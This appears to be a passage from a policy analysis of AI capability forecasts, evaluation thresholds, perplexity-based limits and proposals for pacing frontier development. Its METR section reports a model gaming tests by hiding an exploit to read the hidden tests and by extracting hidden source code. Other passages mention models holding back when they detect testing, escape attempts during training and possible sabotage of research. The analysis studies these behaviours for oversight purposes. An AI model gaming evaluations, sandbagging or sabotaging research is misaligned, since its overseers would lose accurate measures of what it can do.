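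Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to the cyber bill linked to statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. If the law made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, a developer that wanted British customers would have a strong reason to comply. But a developer whose own government had told it to refuse might delay its British release instead, and an escaped model can attack a British hospital even if it was never sold in Britain.

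The government therefore needs a fallback for when access fails. It could ask the American testing centre to share its results when it cannot share the model, which would have given British officials at least some warning in September. It can also keep using the models it already has to find and repair weaknesses in hospitals and utilities, since those repairs help no matter which model an attacker uses next.

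## How accurate capability forecasts have been, and what that does to advance plans

Scenarios can help a government choose what to have ready, but when it should start paying for a new laboratory or a large permanent team depends on when the danger is likely to arrive. Since 2025 several groups have published forecasts of AI capabilities precise enough to check, and most of their forecasts of test scores have been too low.

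The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, recorded the largest forecasting error. In a 2025 study, it asked experts when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The typical expert expected this to take years, but a model had already done it by the time FRI published the forecasts. An agency that had planned to expand its biodefence staff a year or two before the experts' date would have started far too late.

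In spring 2026 FRI asked a panel of experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. METR's chart showed a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. Even with a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would pass 3.4 hours in about four weeks, so the median could be right only if progress almost stopped for nearly eight months.

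In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she had raised her figure in case progress was speeding up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the record she had started from. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

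Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* included a curve on which the 80% time horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, and another commenter pointed out that this was far below the curve. Even the 3 hours 6 minutes reached in May 2026 fell short of it. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have also moved their dates for general AI later. By July 2026, their median date for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. This partly reflects the wording of the question, which requires one system to pass several very different tests, including an old video game. The date therefore depends on whichever test takes longest to pass, and on whether anyone runs it.

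A plan can fail because the forecaster misjudged the trend, the test mismeasured the model, or a high score did not lead to the expected harm. Each of these errors needs a different correction.

### Errors in the trend

The estimated speed of a trend depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, all from the same set of results. The last column shows how long, at each rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would take to reach 40 hours, the level at which its developer has promised to act.

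| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 11 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 7½ months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 5 months |

The longest series has the most data but is partly based on models that nobody uses any more. The shortest is the most relevant if something has changed, but it includes fewer models, so one unusually good release can shift it a lot. A developer whose safeguards take six months to build would be ready in time under the first two estimates and late under the third.

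The UK's AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, then shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although the institute had revised its estimate as soon as the data supported a change.

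People outside the companies also have to estimate the trend from released models. For its November study of Anthropic, METR had the company's scores for every model it had built, including three unreleased ones stronger than any public model. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the trend in these scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could still have said that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

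Outsiders cannot check the new estimate properly either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government that wants to base a budget on this trend must either trust METR's judgement or get access to the same data.

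### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as trying to score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate answers to find out what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software.

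If a developer had promised to bring in stronger safeguards when a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met the trigger on the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, but would have passed it by a wide margin on the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 18 months of progress. Staff who wanted to avoid the expense of the safeguards could defend the lowest figure in good faith.

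How to score an answer that a model gets by cheating depends on the danger being tested for. If the worry is that AI will take over research, the answer is useless work, and METR should count it as a failure. For cyberattacks, finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is much closer to the ability that the trigger is meant to detect. A developer needs to choose the scoring rule before the test, when nobody knows which rule would be convenient.

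The scoring problem also affects Cotra's forecast. A result of 71 hours would put a model far above her range with half the year left, whereas 11.3 hours is below it. If METR cannot settle on a figure, nobody can say how wrong she was, and forecasters cannot learn from the result.

Noise in METR's estimates adds to the problem of cheating. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Changing the suite can also change the estimate for the same model. METR first gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but Lee, writing after METR had adopted a larger suite, puts it at three hours. METR also sometimes publishes a result long after a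 release or skips the model altogether, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a trigger tied to that chart could fail because METR was too busy to publish a result in time.

Anthropic faces a similar problem with one of its thresholds, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR estimates a twofold speed-up, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone therefore speeds up research about 1.8 times, just under the threshold. Cotra read the same report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed it, though Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the disagreement, so Anthropic would do better to act when the upper end of the range passes two than to wait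 for the middle to do so.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks allow the test to measure more capable models for a while. But they take skilled people days or weeks to complete, so METR can include fewer of them, and each has more influence on the result.

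### From a test score to real harm

Even a perfectly measured score covers only what the test contains. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly criticizes METR's original tasks as unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. A computer can mark all of them, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them punish a mistake. An attacker inside a company's network has none of these advantages. Witkin is right that success on the simple versions of tasks leaves open whether models can do the difficult ones, but models that failed the simple versions would hardly manage the difficult ones. He therefore goes too far in concluding that the results are evidence of almost nothing about AI's wider effects.

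The November update gives some idea of the gap between AI progress on tasks with checkable answers and progress on other tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

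OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents succeed at its researchers' actual work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. But on METR's tests, models had been succeeding half the time on tasks of 12 hours or more since February. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the OpenAI data prove the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

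There is a real gap between the two sets of figures, although they are not strictly comparable. Researchers probably hand over harder work as their agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. A doubling of the success rate in seven months is also fast by any ordinary standard. Still, someone who used METR's chart to predict when AI would do a researcher's job would have expected it too early.

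Forecasts in biology can be too slow about test scores and too quick about their real-world effects. The experts in FRI's study expected a model to pass the virology test years later than one did. They also estimated that a pass would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%. Nobody knows whether the risk rose, and the laboratory trial by Hong and co-authors was too small to show whether models of that period helped novices. It would be a mistake to assume that the two errors will cancel out, because the first is well documented, while the size of the second is mostly guesswork, and that error could disappear quickly if someone found a better way to use the models.

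### The chance of being unready

In a hypothetical case, a developer's forecasters expect a dangerous capability in 12 months, and the developer needs six months to prepare. The forecasters give an 80% interval of 4 to 36 months, with a 10% chance that the capability arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later. They use a lognormal distribution, in which the capability is as likely to arrive within a third of the expected time as to take more than three times as long.

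If the developer starts today, it will be unready if the capability arrives within six months. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The spread of the distribution is

σ = ln(36/12) / 1.28 ≈ 0.86,

and the chance of being unready is

Φ(ln(6/12) / σ) = Φ(−0.81) ≈ 21%.

Under the median forecast, the developer has twice as much time as it needs, but it still has a one-in-five chance of being late. If the forecasters are wrong about the trend and the true median is six months, the chance is 50%. An error of that size is quite possible. If they had based the 12-month forecast on a doubling time of eight months, and the true figure was 4.7 months, as in the AI Security Institute's revision, the median would be about seven months and the chance of being late about 43%.

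| When the developer starts | Ready in month | Chance of being unready, median 12 months | Chance of being unready, true median 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with four of the six months' work already done | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| Today, with half the work already done | 3 | 5% | 21% |
| Today, with nothing done | 6 | 21% | 50% |
| In six months, to finish on the expected date | 12 | 50% | 79% |

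In the last row, a manager treats the median as a date and starts in month 6 because it seems efficient to have the safeguards ready exactly when the forecasters expect the danger. By the definition of a median, this leaves a 50% chance that the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready.

Giving managers a range instead of a date would prevent that mistake. If the interval were 8 to 18 months, with the same median, a developer that started today would have about a 1% chance of being late. A manager told only "about 12 months" cannot know whether the chance is 1% or 21%.

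Forecasters tend to make their ranges too narrow. Suppose the developer checks its forecasters' past work and finds that their 80% intervals contained the result only half the time. It should then treat 4 to 36 months as a 50% interval, which raises the chance of being late from 21% to about 34%. This correction is simple, but a company can make it only if it has kept and scored its old forecasts. Cotra's article is useful because it scores past forecasts, and companies could publish similar reviews of the forecasts behind their safety plans.

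Doing the cheap work early helps a developer more than any improvement in the forecast it can realistically expect. Writing the standard, choosing suppliers and recruiting a few specialists might take three of the six months but only a small part of the money. Having this work done already cuts the developer's chance of being late from 21% to 5%, or from 50% to 21% if the danger comes twice as fast as expected. The cost-loss rule also supports such cheap steps even when the danger is unlikely. The approach fails only when the expensive part is also the slow part, as with a new laboratory, because nobody can then shorten the wait cheaply.

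### Several indicators, and estimates of uplift

A developer can also rely on more than one test. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. METR (2026) had only ten business days for the work and called the evaluation preliminary.

METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to speed up the training of a language model. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The measure has no maximum score, and it includes the computing power used in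 experiments. However, the human cost is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate, and METR calls it very uncertain.

Anyone using several indicators has to decide how many must turn positive. Suppose each of five tests gives a false alarm 10% of the time and catches a real danger 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
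| One test alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.2% |
| At least two of five | 8% | 3% |
| All five | Almost never | 83% |

Requiring two of five tests is better in both respects than relying on a single test. A developer could start cheap preparations when any one test gives a worrying score, and costly ones when two do. Requiring all five is a bad rule for safety, but companies may end up following it if they act on a worrying score only after debating whether the reassuring ones outweigh it.

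The assumption that the five indicators are independent is weak. A model that recognises it is being tested and holds back may do so in all five, and weak elicitation would lower every score. The indicators therefore need to come from different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, success on real work and the number of escape attempts during training.

None of these indicators directly measures how much a model helps somebody do harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this as a ratio, U, which is what people achieve with the model divided by what they achieve without it. If people can't do the task at all on their own, U is infinite, which they would treat as a warning in itself. Their studies would compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model.

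Such trials take months, and companies release models much faster. The paper therefore proposes a surrogate model, which estimates U for a new AI model from its benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where each B is a score on a benchmark and each β is a weight that researchers fit using earlier human trials. They would run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the estimate crossed a limit set in advance.

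This would be a sensible way to decide which models to test on people first. It is still a weak trigger for expensive safeguards, mainly because so few good trials exist. Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing studies have too few participants, lack proper control groups or use methods too different to compare. If researchers fit five weights to eight noisy trials, the formula will match the old results well and predict new ones badly. The newest model is also always the hardest to predict, because its scores lie beyond the range of the earlier data. Once every model scores nearly 100% on a benchmark, its scores can no longer show an increase in uplift.

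The trials have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, which adds another uncertain step. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks that researchers didn't use to fit the relationship. That is a modest standard, because a predictor that explains 25% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 13%. To avoid missing real effects, they ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. A developer could apply the same caution to the substitute by acting on the top of its estimated range.

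### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a simpler indicator. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, supported such shared thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would use perplexity alongside other tests.

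A language model gives a probability to each possible next token in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 100% would score zero. Developers minimise the same quantity during pretraining and call it the loss.

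| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Further major capabilities, as yet unknown |

The middle column follows from the first, assuming natural logarithms, and it shows how small the differences are.

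A model's loss is easier to forecast than a dangerous capability, partly because it is an average over very many predictions, so luck hardly affects it. Loss also follows a smooth scaling law, so a company can train several small models and extend the curve to a large one. A capability such as breaking into a network depends on a long chain of steps. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the chain in about 8% of attempts, and at 98% per step this rises to about 36%. A small, steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in how often the whole chain succeeds.

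The curve does not show which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not at all clear in advance what GPT-4 or the later models would be able to do, and he does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. He forecasts only that something important will happen, which is a reason to prepare general measures such as monitoring and isolation but does not help in choosing between biodefence and network security. The loss itself may also become harder to forecast. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing power, and Pachocki thinks AI could start producing fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Curves based on older methods would then predict too slow a fall.

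Losses are hard to compare across laboratories because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token. Another company's software splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and its model has an average loss of 1.00. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, even though the first has a lower average loss. Dividing the total loss by the length of the original text, usually in bytes, corrects for the difference in tokens.

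It doesn't solve the problem of what text to use. Infocom notes that nobody else can verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from internal code that outsiders cannot see. A model trained mostly on code will also do better on such a test than one trained mostly on novels, even if the second is more capable. Direct comparison is possible, though. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft ran one of its models on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the figures are comparable because both companies split text in the same way. An independent body could test every company's models on a secret set of texts, replacing it regularly so that nobody could train on it.

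Perplexity's most serious defect is that it doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Letting a model reason at length before it answers can improve its abilities dramatically without changing its score, as Pachocki says. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same in OpenAI's data, although GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, scored better. OpenAI first treated models as High in biology during those years. A limit set midway between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5.2, despite the newer model's gains from reasoning and other later training. A company that had reached an agreed limit could also move its computing power to reinforcement learning and continue to produce more dangerous models. Perplexity can therefore serve as one trigger among several, as Altman and Brockman suggest,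 but a low-risk score on it should never override a worrying result on another test.

The proposal is unfinished as a pre-commitment. Pachocki gave no initial limit or date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His example of a milestone that would let developers continue is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. These gaps matter because a limit near 0.70 would bind some companies much sooner than others, and each will prefer a number it has not yet reached.

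Even so, loss has a practical advantage over the tests in current safety frameworks because developers record it throughout pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore stop a run before the model is finished. A developer can also predict, before the run begins, roughly when the run will reach that limit. The developer could start building safeguards based on that prediction, then use the measured loss to decide whether to continue training.

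### Pacing without a capability forecast

In August, the AI Futures Project published a different set of limits in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which offers four tentative options for American law. Most restrict what companies do with computing power or their models, so they depend less on predicting when a particular capability will arrive.

| Option | Rule | Main difficulty |
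|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones | It needs a rule for resuming |
| Computing shares | For example, at least 70% goes to running models for customers and 25% to safety work that the company publishes | More efficient methods get more out of the remaining 5% |
| Age limit | Companies may use a model for AI research only when it finished training at least, say, nine months ago | Auditors must recognise AI research |
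| Risk limit | For example, less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors | Nobody can measure such a risk reliably |

They would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk limit, choosing either the computing shares or the age limit on the way.

OpenAI's superalignment pledge left open what counts as safety research. With the computing shares, Lifland and colleagues would avoid having auditors decide this. Companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety share, with few exceptions. A company that used the share for secret work on more capable models would therefore be easy to catch, and one that did such work openly would be giving it to competitors.

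But capping the share of computing power limits one input, and progress may come from others. According to 80,000 Hours, METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. If training methods became three times as efficient, the remaining 5% would accomplish what 15% does now. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Perplexity could help, because it would reflect gains in pretraining efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. The unified index of test scores they suggest would also reflect improvements in reasoning, which perplexity does not capture.

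The age limit doesn't depend on test scores, since auditors only have to know when a model finished training. If time horizons double every four months, a model that finished nine months ago has about a fifth of the horizon of the newest one. The limit would slow the loop in which AI builds better AI, and it would give staff nine months to discover whether a model was trying to sabotage their work. Nine months is much longer than the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The drawbacks are larger too, and the rule would not stop a customer from using a new model to attack a hospital.

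The risk limit comes closest to what the public cares about, and Lifland and colleagues consider it the ideal if a government can carry it out well. Unlike a fixed limit on computing power, it would reward a company for choosing safer methods. It also requires the most accurate forecasts. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, and assessors would have to distinguish a company at 0.5% from one at 2% with no past catastrophes to check their estimates against. Forecasters are not ready to do this, since they could not agree within a factor of 20 on the time horizon of one finished model. A government could begin with the age limit or the computing shares, which auditors can check from company records, and ask assessors to publish risk estimates for several years before it attached any penalty to them.
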